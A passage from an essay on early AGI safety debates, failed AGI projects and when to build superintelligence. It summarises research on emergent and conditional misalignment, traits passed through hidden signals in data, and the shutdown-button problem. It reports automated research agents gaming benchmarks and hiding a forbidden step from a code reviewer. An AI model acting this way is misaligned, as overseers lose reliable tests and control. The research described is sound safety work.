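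Wang also thought nobody yet had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, and that people were unlikely to learn how to make AGI safe until they correctly understood what AGI was. Muehlhauser asked whether "more research" was always the route to safety, citing experiments that make bird flu deadlier.

Muehlhauser's main reply distinguished a system's final goals from the instrumental goals that serve them. As a system learns, it will change its methods, but it has a reason to protect its final goals. For example, an AI that wants to win chess matches will win fewer if it lets someone remove that goal. He added that some of the work didn't depend on any particular AGI design. People could study what humans want, for instance, because nobody can tell a machine to provide it without knowing what it is.

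Both arguments have weak points. Children are born with human instincts that parents can rely on, such as a wish for approval and some capacity for sympathy, but an AI might have nothing similar for its teachers to work with. Muehlhauser assumed that a system's final goals are distinct enough for it to recognise and defend them. That is a natural assumption about a program with its goal written in one place, but a system that has learned everything from examples might not hold its goals in any one place.

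Goertzel, in his own exchange with Muehlhauser, doubted that a highly intelligent system would have a stupid goal. If someone built a superintelligence to calculate the digits of pi and connected it to the real world, he expected it to end up with a less idiotic goal. Muehlhauser asked why an intelligent system would judge its own final goal to be stupid and replace it. Goertzel answered that a superhuman mind might not be optimising anything in a sense that people could recognise, just as a dog would miss most of human life if it thought of us only as creatures that eat and mate. He may be right, but if an AI's behaviour fits none of our concepts, it would be hard for us to learn about it by trial and error.

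Goertzel was more convincing about the debate itself. He thought that both sides had strong intuitions but could prove only much weaker claims. Muehlhauser's side could show that a superhuman AGI could plausibly kill everyone, and Goertzel could show that OpenCog could plausibly turn out benevolent if people raised it well. He observed that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria.

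This describes collective planning accurately. It leaves open how sure a developer should be before starting, because a developer can hold itself to a stricter standard than the law requires, as Yudkowsky did in 2002.

### The fastest route and the safest one

By 2013, the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That year, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of its strategy: Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

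Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", meaning a clumsy assembly of whatever works. A team that thought about safety from the start would build something very different, as engineers design autopilot software differently from programs that only have to solve a problem cheaply.

Yudkowsky thought that someone might reuse individual pieces of a finished system, but probably could not fit a Friendly design on top of the whole. If he was right, a developer can't simply build the fast version and make it safe afterwards. Switching to a safe design would take nearly as much effort as starting again, and the developer would have to make that effort just when it had a working product ready to sell.

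Steinhardt saw the question more as a matter of degree. He argued that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add the results. Amodei doubted that vision systems made an AI dangerous, even though nobody builds them with safety in mind or can read their inner workings. Even Yudkowsky did not want every component designed from first principles. He largely agreed with Amodei, provided that people understood the learning method and the system only formed beliefs, but he became nervous when a system of that kind decided how the AI would modify itself.

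They disagreed more sharply about testing. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has made people happy 10,000 times, always by making them smile. Its programmers conclude that it wants people to be happy. The AI then becomes powerful enough to cover everything with smiley faces, and does so, because it wanted smiles all along.

The 10,000 successes came when the AI had no way to get smiles without happiness. He accepted relying on statistics when the next trial is like the earlier ones. If you have drawn a thousand good items from a well-mixed barrel, for example, the next one will very probably be good too. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that has just become superintelligent, because its new abilities make the next trial different from the earlier ones.

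Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with such a brittle grasp of the world would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood. An AI can notice that its beliefs are false when its predictions fail, but it gets no such warning about a wrong goal, because a goal is not a prediction that can turn out false.

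Karnofsky agreed that the problem was extremely hard, and saw that as the reason to wait for better tools. He thought the right laboratory was one where "you're able to poke your AI", and found it strange to try to solve everything now by pure theory. Yudkowsky expected people who relied on supervising an AI to end up with one that manipulated them. But Muehlhauser, who was on Yudkowsky's side, said he expected to learn certain things only by trying to build the systems, not through philosophy alone.

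Yudkowsky offered one problem that people could study without an AGI. In it, an AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible has a shutdown button. Steinhardt pointed out that it is easy to write a program that stops whenever a certain input changes from zero to one. But an AI that plans ahead can predict that being switched off means a shorter stack, so it has a reason to cover the button with its hand. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an AI that pursues its goal intelligently and has no such reason, even after rewriting its own code. Steinhardt thought this harder version depended on several other unsolved problems and was the wrong one to work on first.

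The conversation also shows the risk of theorising about machines that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had lost. Steinhardt corrected him at once, and neural networks are now the basis of every leading model. By his own account, Yudkowsky had gone through about ten failed theories before *Creating Friendly AI*, and by 2013 he considered that one "crap" too, though better than what other people were inventing. He found the flaws by thinking, without building the machine, but anyone who had confidently followed the 2001 design would have been working from a plan he later rejected.

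Muehlhauser's forecast was about half right. The leading models are less of a kluge than he expected, since developers train one very large network and use it for almost everything. But they chose this method because it worked, and nobody would have picked it for safety. Yudkowsky had said that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he feared, it would be because people could easily read an AI's concepts. So far, people cannot read most of what goes on inside these networks.

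### What people learned only from working models

Researchers now have the laboratory that Karnofsky wanted, and some of their findings there would have been very hard to work out in advance.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the retrained model gave them 20% of the time. These answers included praise for Nazi ideology, recommendations to commit crimes and claims that AIs should enslave humans.

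The effect did not appear in models that the researchers trained on secure code, or when they used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a security class. They therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. They call the effect emergent misalignment and say it surprised even researchers in the field.

This partly supports Wang, because what the model learned in training changed its apparent values far more than anyone had intended. But it also undermines his comparison with raising a child. The model picked up careless programming habits and started praising Hitler, which no teacher would expect of a pupil who picked up the same habits.

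In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used the flawed code to make GPT-4.1 misaligned and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any with sinister associations, such as 666 and 187, the section of California's penal code that covers murder. Another model trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned, even though people who inspected those numbers beforehand would have seen nothing wrong with them.

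The results are less encouraging for Goertzel's plan to learn from early, simple systems. Betley and colleagues found hardly any emergent misalignment in weaker models, but a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is more capable than GPT-4o. Someone who had run the same experiment on a toddler-level AI would probably have concluded there was no problem. Experimenters found this problem while the models were still easy to contain, so nobody was hurt. But experiments on weaker models can't show whether some later problem will first appear in a model too powerful to contain.

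### Fixes that pass the test

One way researchers tried to remove emergent misalignment was to mix good training examples in with the bad ones. Betley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, which suggests a comfortable margin of safety.

Three months later, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the margin was partly illusory. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked the same eight questions both in the standard form and with an added instruction to put the answer into a small code template, which made the questions look a little more like the training examples.

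| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, with the code template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

They sampled each question 100 times. At these rates, the standard test of the GPT-4o model with 20% insecure code would produce at most three bad answers in 800, which a tester might dismiss as noise. Adding the template would raise the number to about 180.

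They got a similar result when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to someone who complained of being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour *after* the insecure code didn't remove the hidden misalignment either.

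This is close to what Yudkowsky described in 2013. The model passes its tests, the programmers believe they have fixed it, and the bad behaviour returns when the situation changes. The change can be much smaller than he had in mind, and the model doesn't have to be superintelligent. However, Dubiński and colleagues learned which changes matter by trying them on working models. Yudkowsky's argument gave people a reason to distrust the standard test, but they couldn't have predicted from it that questions about fishing would matter.

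A cleverer remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise, so that learning it is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests this on models that learn to cheat at their tasks. Cheating normally comes with a clear rise in other kinds of misalignment, but the inoculated models scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

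The same researchers then tried to get this effect by changing the model's beliefs. They trained it on invented documents until it maintained, even under hostile questioning and in debate, that cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model still became misaligned. In theory the two methods should have the same effect, and only an experiment could show that one works and the other doesn't.

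Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions resembling the inoculation prompt can later set off the misalignment in an inoculated model, even when they mean the opposite of the prompt. This happens less often if the model trains on its own answers or on examples that include reasoning, but it still happens.

### A contest between planning and trying

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing the early community's dispute directly, although its purpose was to find out whether AI agents can do alignment research. The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature,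 proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. On each benchmark, this is

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raises honesty from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents had to do well on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable.

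For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. They could read and think, but not test their ideas and revise them. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

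That is a poor result for planning without feedback, but Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct. The agents tested roughly 150 methods for each failure, while people supplied 30 ideas in total, and the best of 150 noisy scores will look good partly by luck. People who could see their scores and try again might have done much better, which would also support building and learning.

The winning methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost roughly $130 for 6.4 hours, compared with up to $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the computers that trained the models.

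Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. The agents had explicit rules, so it was at least possible to recognise when they broke them.

Chen and colleagues chose failures for which a benchmark can measure whether a fix works. They left out problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, or supervising work that people can't judge. An automated researcher working on those problems could make a mistake or cheat, and its human supervisors might accept the result. Trial and error requires a way to recognise errors, and people do not yet have a reliable one for these problems, even with plenty of capable models to experiment on.

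Yudkowsky's shutdown problem is partly of this kind. Testers can observe whether a model leaves its shutdown button alone today, but they also need to know why it does so and whether that reason would survive once the model could rewrite itself. A good score on today's test doesn't establish either.

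## How did the early AGI projects' own plans turn out?

The people who argued over whether to design AGI first or learn by building it also made plans for their own projects. The target dates in those plans have passed, so we can now see how much of AGI development a small group could plan with the knowledge it had.

### Yudkowsky's plan for 2010

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010. He chose that date because he expected molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive around then and lead quickly to weapons that might kill everyone. The date was not an estimate of how long the work would take. He thought AI would otherwise arrive around 2020, so someone had to speed it up by ten years, and he thought finishing in 2005 would be even safer.

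Yudkowsky worked backwards from the finished seed AI and got fourteen stages, most of which belonged to two lines of work. Flare was a new programming language that would make programs easier for an AI to read and annotate. Aicore was the open-source AI at the centre of the plan, and programmers would add modules to it on subjects such as chess or cash flow.

| Stage | What it would provide | Expected time |
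|---|---|---|
| Flare Zero | A simplified first version of the language | Six months to a year until release, one to two years until stable enough for AI work |
| Aicore One | A program that can reason about any subject for which someone has written a module | Two to three years until it does something impressive, then another year until businesses can use it |
| Later versions of Flare and Aicore | AI as part of the language, a worldwide pool where AIs share what they learn, and an AI that can improve its own code | No estimate |
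| Elisson | The seed AI | No estimate |

He called the estimates wild guesses, and thought it "pointless and unrealistic" to work out schedules beyond Flare Zero or Aicore One. He did not expect many users in the first four years. If an AI gold rush had begun by then, he thought it should be possible to finish the remaining work in another six years. But six years is just what was left of ten after the first four, so the plan had no real estimate for its hardest part.

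Yudkowsky wanted about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. That would pay for one programmer on Flare and himself on Aicore. About $10 million would pay for full development teams and professional writers. With $100 million to $1 billion, he thought the institute would definitely reach the Singularity, possibly even before nanotechnology arrived. He admitted these figures might be wrong by a factor of ten.

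The plan was careful in other ways. He dropped an earlier idea of running the AI across the internet because too much could go wrong. He did not want to rely on 16-hour days, since a team already working at its limit has no spare capacity for emergencies. His fallback in case nanotechnology came first included survival stations in space.

Much of this detailed planning was meant to keep other people from interfering or sharing in the decisions. Yudkowsky was ready to move the project to Australia or China, or underground, if the United States restricted AI research. He wanted the engineers to decide how to program the final AI, and thought that even a vote of the whole planet would probably not help.

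The organisational part of Yudkowsky's plan went well, and the non-profit Singularity Institute he had proposed existed by July 2000. The technical part became obsolete at about the same time, when he switched to a private team and cut the timeline to three stages. Flare never became a widely used language, no industry grew up around Aicore, and there had been no seed AI or nanotechnological war by the end of 2010.

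He changed the plan because he changed his mind about the design. Lack of money doesn't explain the change, since he made it when he came to believe he might need less, and no experiment had failed, since nobody had built Aicore. In 2002 he changed his mind again and decided that his earlier designs would have been disastrous, so by his own later judgement it was fortunate that nobody carried out the plan on schedule.

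Yudkowsky called source code the natural domain of AI and correctly expected businesses to pay for a machine that helped them write and debug programs, which is now one of the main uses of AI. But he rejected the idea that a mind could come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, and today's leading models are much closer to that idea than to Aicore.

### Webmind runs out of money

*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, describes the company's rise and fall. Goertzel and five co-founders aimed to build the first truly intelligent computer program. They got their first outside money in early 1998, enough for about three months. They had no long timetable and planned to fund the work by selling parts of the unfinished program.

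The first product predicted financial markets from the news. By Goertzel's account it worked well, but customers had heard too many similar promises from frauds and people who were fooling themselves. Readers of a *Wall Street Journal* article then provided enough money for another half-year. After that, a friend's loan and then venture capital kept the company going. More than once, the money reached the bank a couple of hours before payroll was due.

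The technical plan kept changing too. Goertzel began with a theory of the mind as a large population of small programs that recognise patterns in one another. In 1999 the code became too complicated to extend, and the company's Brazilian team rewrote the core from scratch. The researchers had also tried to get the system to learn language by finding patterns in texts. This worked badly, so they added rules written by linguists. They then decided that the machine had to grow up like a child, and built it a small world of files and folders. They hoped the machine would understand moving house by comparing it with moving a file.

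Today's language models learn by finding patterns in text, though with far more text and computing power than Webmind had. Webmind turned away from an approach that later worked, but its decision was reasonable given the computers of 1999.

At the start of 2001, all the parts of the system ran together for the first time, in more than 750,000 lines of code. The system was hundreds of times too slow to teach. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and the team could find good values only through experiments that the machine was too slow to run. One engineer then rewrote the central part in about 5,000 lines, which Goertzel hoped would solve the speed problem.

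By then the internet boom was over. An overseas media company pulled out of a planned investment after eight months of negotiation, and much of a replacement funding round fell through.

Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and his own inexperience, but he did not think he could have made the research much faster. He argued that creative research is inherently inefficient because a team has to start down many paths that turn out to be dead ends. He wished he had raised enough money for five years at the start, as companies that design computer chips sometimes do. This kind of plan is sensible for research because it sets how long people can keep looking without deciding in advance what they will find.

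Even with enough time and money, the early projects might have produced nothing. Goertzel himself mentions Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down in a formal language everything a ten-year-old knows. In 2001 it was still running and had a very large database but no thinking program.

He thought Webmind was three-quarters finished when it closed. He compared it to a rocket missing only its nosecone, and imagined an investor replying that the engineers would then have to rebuild something else. That objection was reasonable, because the team had already thought it was almost finished in 1999 and again in late 2000.

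### A map without a route

In October 2009, AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to work on a shared roadmap. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2012) presents the result. Its twelve co-authors include Goertzel and researchers from IBM and several universities. They thought the best way to reach AGI was for many research groups to coordinate their work, and that the greatest obstacle was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

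A technology roadmap usually leads from a known starting point to an agreed result, and at first the group had neither. For the result, they adopted a goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, who wanted a general system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. For the starting point they chose a newborn child. They then placed six milestones between the two, according to how much mental development each would require in a human:

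- *Video games:* learning to play many unfamiliar games from the picture, the sound and the score.
- *Preschool:* learning through blocks, balls and conversation, as a robot or a virtual character.
- *Reading:* working through the primary-school reading curriculum and passing the children's tests.
- *Stories and scenes:* watching a film and retelling it in words, or turning a story into a film.
- *School:* joining a real high-school class as a virtual pupil and keeping up with the others.
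- *The Wozniak Test:* entering a stranger's house as a robot, finding the kitchen and making coffee. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, had doubted that any robot would ever do this.

Adams and colleagues listed fourteen areas of competence to test, such as memory, reasoning and social interaction. They suggested that doing well in half of them would be very substantial progress towards AGI, and that a system that did well in 90% would be "almost there". But they could not agree on a definition of general intelligence or find a precise way to measure progress.

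The roadmap deliberately does not say which abilities should come first. Researchers in developmental robotics usually started with seeing and moving, while those who used formal logic preferred to start with language and reasoning. Any fixed order would have favoured one group's approach. The roadmap therefore has no route, dates or budget.

Leaving the order of development open turned out to be wise. In 2015, DeepMind described a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, although it had to be trained separately on each one. By 2023, language models could pass many school exams without first being trained on preschool tasks, while no robot could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A roadmap that followed the order of human childhood would have directed money to robots with the abilities of toddlers, which is what Goertzel wanted to build with his 2010 budget.

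But researchers had no reason to change what they were doing, because the map accommodated every approach. Adams and colleagues asked others to help turn it into detailed tasks with agreed scores, but the field never adopted a standard set. The map was a rare attempt by the early AGI community to plan across projects, and it dealt with how to compare systems. The group left the social effects of AGI for others to study and did not ask whether or when anyone should build it.

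### OpenCog's decade

OpenCog made more definite promises. Its roadmap for 2009 to 2011 scheduled work month by month as the early part of a longer project to build human-level AGI. A 2011 timetable set out a series of developmental stages leading to "full-on human level AGI" in 2019–2021.

Mahoney reviewed the results for OpenCog's four main components just as that period began, in a post that Goertzel answered in *The future of AGI* (2019), a thread on the AGI list. DeSTIN, a vision system, could recognise handwritten digits. MOSES evolved small programs to fit its training data. Neither ran on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. RelEx, the language system, relied on rules, so it broke easily, struggled with ambiguous sentences and could not learn well from ordinary text. AtomSpace was meant to store the system's knowledge and connect the other components, but it ran poorly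 across many computers and the developers never integrated it. By then investors and developers had lost interest.

Goertzel agreed that OpenCog had attracted less money and moved more slowly than he had hoped, but he still thought its basic architecture was sound. He pointed out that the inventors of neural networks also lacked money and made slow progress in the 1960s and early 1970s. Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, compared AGI research to astronomy, where amateurs can enjoy using binoculars but important discoveries require something like the Hubble telescope.

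OpenCog was indeed short of money. In about 2009, a project status update said that some of the main developers had to spend time on other work, and asked for donations. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Goertzel wrote that his company was still paying for a small amount of OpenCog work through commercial projects.

Goertzel and Mahoney also disagreed about how a machine would acquire knowledge. Mahoney thought the speed at which people can talk would limit how fast it learned. In *The future of AGI*, Goertzel answered that once researchers had largely solved language, an AI could learn a great deal by reading the Web. Five days later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from millions of web pages. Goertzel was right about the source of the knowledge but had the order backwards, because the models became good at language by training on text from the Web.

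ChatGPT came out less than a year after the period in OpenCog's timetable ended, so the date was not absurd, but OpenCog played no part in it. A planner can be roughly right about when a technology will arrive and still be wrong about who will build it and how.

### Why the projects failed

Computing power was a problem for Webmind. Suppose its system was 300 times too slow. If computers doubled in speed for the same price every eighteen months, they would have been fast enough after about eight doublings, or twelve years, in 2013. OpenCog, which had some of the same leaders and ideas, had the computers of 2013 but still did not have a machine that could learn like a child. This suggests that speed was not the only thing missing, though OpenCog was a different program and may have needed far more power than Webmind's engineers thought.

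It is harder to judge how much a lack of money held OpenCog back. Goertzel needed money to build the demonstration that might have attracted more, but a promising approach can sometimes show its value cheaply. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two graphics cards made for video games and won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large companies soon invested heavily in neural networks. OpenCog had more money than those two cards cost but never produced a comparable result.

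Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, report that experts surveyed at a 2009 AGI conference were sceptical that massive funding would make much difference, especially if it went to only a few approaches. This counts against the idea that a well-funded worldwide project could have produced AGI at that time, but it does not show that the modest sum OpenCog was asking for would have been wasted.

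A mistaken technical idea probably did the most damage. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both expected people to design the separate parts of a mind and work out how they fit together. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007), Goertzel wrote that after giving a talk at Google, he was convinced the company was not seriously trying to build AGI. He thought AGI was a deep conceptual problem that a team focused on great programming and lots of data would not solve. Another AGI researcher told him that Google would produce a "cute toolbox" of clever algorithms and raw data, far from AGI. Ten years later, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's leading language models.

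Goertzel also predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, Google would buy it instead of building it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so he may turn out to be half right. At the same talk, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, joked that he had put human-level intelligence in the company's planning spreadsheet for 2030, which now looks like a better forecast than 2010 or 2019–2021.

More money would not have corrected a mistaken idea quickly. It would have paid for more people to work on the same design, and they might have learned sooner that it did not work. But OpenCog's failure does not prove that the design could not work. In a later roadmap, *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu admit that complex AGI designs were still only partly built and not tested enough. Neural networks also looked hopeless at times, but people remember the exceptions, and most ideas that look hopeless for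 decades never recover.

Planning itself is harder to blame. Webmind changed its design repeatedly, while Goertzel stuck with OpenCog's basic architecture for a decade, and neither produced AGI. Yudkowsky could plan how to start a non-profit because many people had done it before, and the steps and legal fees were known. Nobody had built a thinking machine, so he had no comparable experience to guide his plans for the later stages.

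### How much can a few small projects show?

These are only a few cases, and they are not independent. Goertzel led Webmind and OpenCog and helped write the roadmap. All of the projects came from one small community whose members read each other's work and shared many assumptions.

Small AGI projects without much of a plan failed as well. When Webmind closed, two of its engineers each set out to build a thinking machine, and neither produced an AGI. One went home to Bulgaria to work alone in his flat and said it would take three months. The other planned to build his while wandering around Europe and expected it to take years.

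Almost any small project would have failed, so these failures are weak evidence about the value of planning. Suppose an unplanned project had a 1% chance of success and good planning doubled it to 2%. Three planned projects would then all fail 94% of the time, only slightly less often than the 97% expected if planning made no difference.

The plans are better evidence about how long technical forecasts stay accurate. Yudkowsky's design was out of date within seven months, Webmind had to rewrite its core within about two years, and another technology overtook OpenCog before its timetable ran out. A worldwide project with much more money would have had the same problem, because it would have had to consult the same researchers.

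## When should AGI be built?

OpenCog's developers aimed for 2019–2021 because they thought they could finish by then, whereas Yudkowsky chose 2010 because he thought the world would be in more danger if AGI came later. Choosing a date on grounds like Yudkowsky's involves a tradeoff. During a delay, people die whom a well-designed superintelligence (an AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) might have saved, but safety researchers also get more time, which makes the launch less likely to end in catastrophe. The best date depends most on whose lives count, but also on how fast people are dying, how large the risk is and how quickly safety work reduces it.

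### Counting everyone who might ever live

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, even though he estimated that each second of delay in spreading through the nearby galaxies loses about 10^14 potential lives, even if they are all ordinary biological humans. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction would lose all of them.

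If the good future would last a billion years, almost any useful safety work would justify delaying AGI. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, so it would justify a delay of ten million years. A twenty-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by two millionths of a percentage point.

People who want faster development dispute the whole approach. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* identifies Bostrom's essay as the source of the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medicine or even war, because it threatens humanity's existence. But the ten-million-year figure also assumes that the world is safe while AGI is delayed, and both sides can check that assumption.

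### The danger of waiting

Some people in the early AGI community thought waiting was the greater danger. Goertzel and Pitt wanted careful builders to hurry so they would finish before careless ones. In December 2011, Kevin Haskell argued on the Extropians list for developing health technologies and uploading (copying a mind into a computer) as fast as possible. He thought people would then be more capable when AGI arrived, and might merge with it.

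Sandberg (2011), a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *Organizations to "Speed Up" the Creation of AGI?*. He guessed that the world runs a 0.1 to 1% risk of global disaster every year, with nuclear war as his main example. Some estimates put the chance of a nuclear exchange during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three, and one such crisis in 66 years of nuclear weapons gives a risk of 0.5% a year. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding a disaster for ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000, so the guess, though rough, is enough to rule out a delay of ten million years.

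In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) argues that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than it adds to the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk and that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk from other causes is 1% a year, the top of Sandberg's range, the best time to launch is in about 17 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 9%. If the risk from other causes is 0.1% a year, the best time is in about 38 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 1%.

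Those waits are probably too short for someone who cares only about extinction, because Sandberg included disasters that many people would survive. He acknowledged that a nuclear war might kill "just" a few hundred million. Still, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people would accept much higher risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. A technique that halves the risk could persuade someone to launch who would otherwise have waited.

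Haskell's proposal also raised the question of which technology should come first. Sandberg wrote the chance of surviving AGI and then uploading as P1 × P2, and the chance of surviving uploading and then AGI as P3 × P4. His colleagues tended to think that a friendly superintelligence would raise P2 by making uploading much safer. Uploads would add a lot of brainpower but would not be superintelligent, so they might do little to raise P4. If they didn't make AGI any safer, P4 would equal P1, and uploading should come first only if it is safer without a superintelligence's help than with it. Sandberg personally favoured uploading first, but said the answer was still annoyingly uncertain after a month's study.

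He did not want anyone to stop AI research, and doubted that anyone could. Instead, he told AI researchers that if they expected AGI to transform the world, they could not assume it would be safe without a theory of why. How much caution they needed depended on how suddenly AGI would arrive. In a slow transition, many people and machines of differing power could hold each other in check, as people do now through laws, police and markets. In a fast one, a single machine could act more or less unchecked.

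### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gets very different dates by counting only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century if nothing changes.

His simplest case is a choice between launching today and never launching. Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Without it, people can expect about 40 more years on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom supposes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year. At that constant rate, a person could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400.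 Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *p* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Nearly all of that 97% comes from the cure for ageing. If success meant only 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also calculates that if each year of life after AGI were twice as good, the 33% would rise to 67% and the 97% to 98.6%.

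The 97% threshold is only the risk at which building AGI would leave average life expectancy unchanged. At a 90% risk, people could expect 140 more years on average, but there would be a 90% chance that they all die at once. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a reader that the 97% was not meant to show what risk is acceptable.

### How safety work moves the date

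A launch today also has to compete with a safer launch later. Suppose safety work shrinks the remaining risk at a rate *r*, and a fraction *m*₀ of people die each year before AGI. In one more year of waiting, the chance of catastrophe falls by about *r* × *p*. But *m*₀ of the people die, and each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. So waiting is worthwhile while, roughly,

*r* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*).

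Bostrom derives the exact rule by finding the date that gives the highest life expectancy. Writing *m*₁ for the death rate after a successful launch, he finds that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20%, or 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

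The best wait before launching AGI is longest when safety work reduces the risk slowly, but fast enough to be worth waiting for. At a starting risk of 50%, if safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, it is best to launch immediately, because too many people would die before the work made much difference. If it removes 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

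This makes the date depend on numbers that nobody knows. Benchmarks can show that a fix has removed most of one kind of bad behaviour from today's models, but they don't show what share of the extinction risk it has removed.

Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. The waits below assume that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| What the calculation includes | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
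|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also values each later year 3% less | at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also makes life after AGI twice as good | at once | at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also gives extra years diminishing value | at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The 3% discount has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. It makes 1,400 future years worth about 33 years today, and 40 future years worth about 18. A long life is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

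Assuming a better life after AGI again brings the date forward, but only up to a limit. With the 3% discount and 10% yearly safety progress, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards. This is because a larger benefit also makes it more important to get the benefit at all, and waiting improves the chance of that.

The last row reflects that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Most people care more about the next ten years than about ten years a millennium from now. Bostrom takes the strength of this preference from studies of how people value health, and finds that it lengthens the waits only moderately.

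### The wrong death rate

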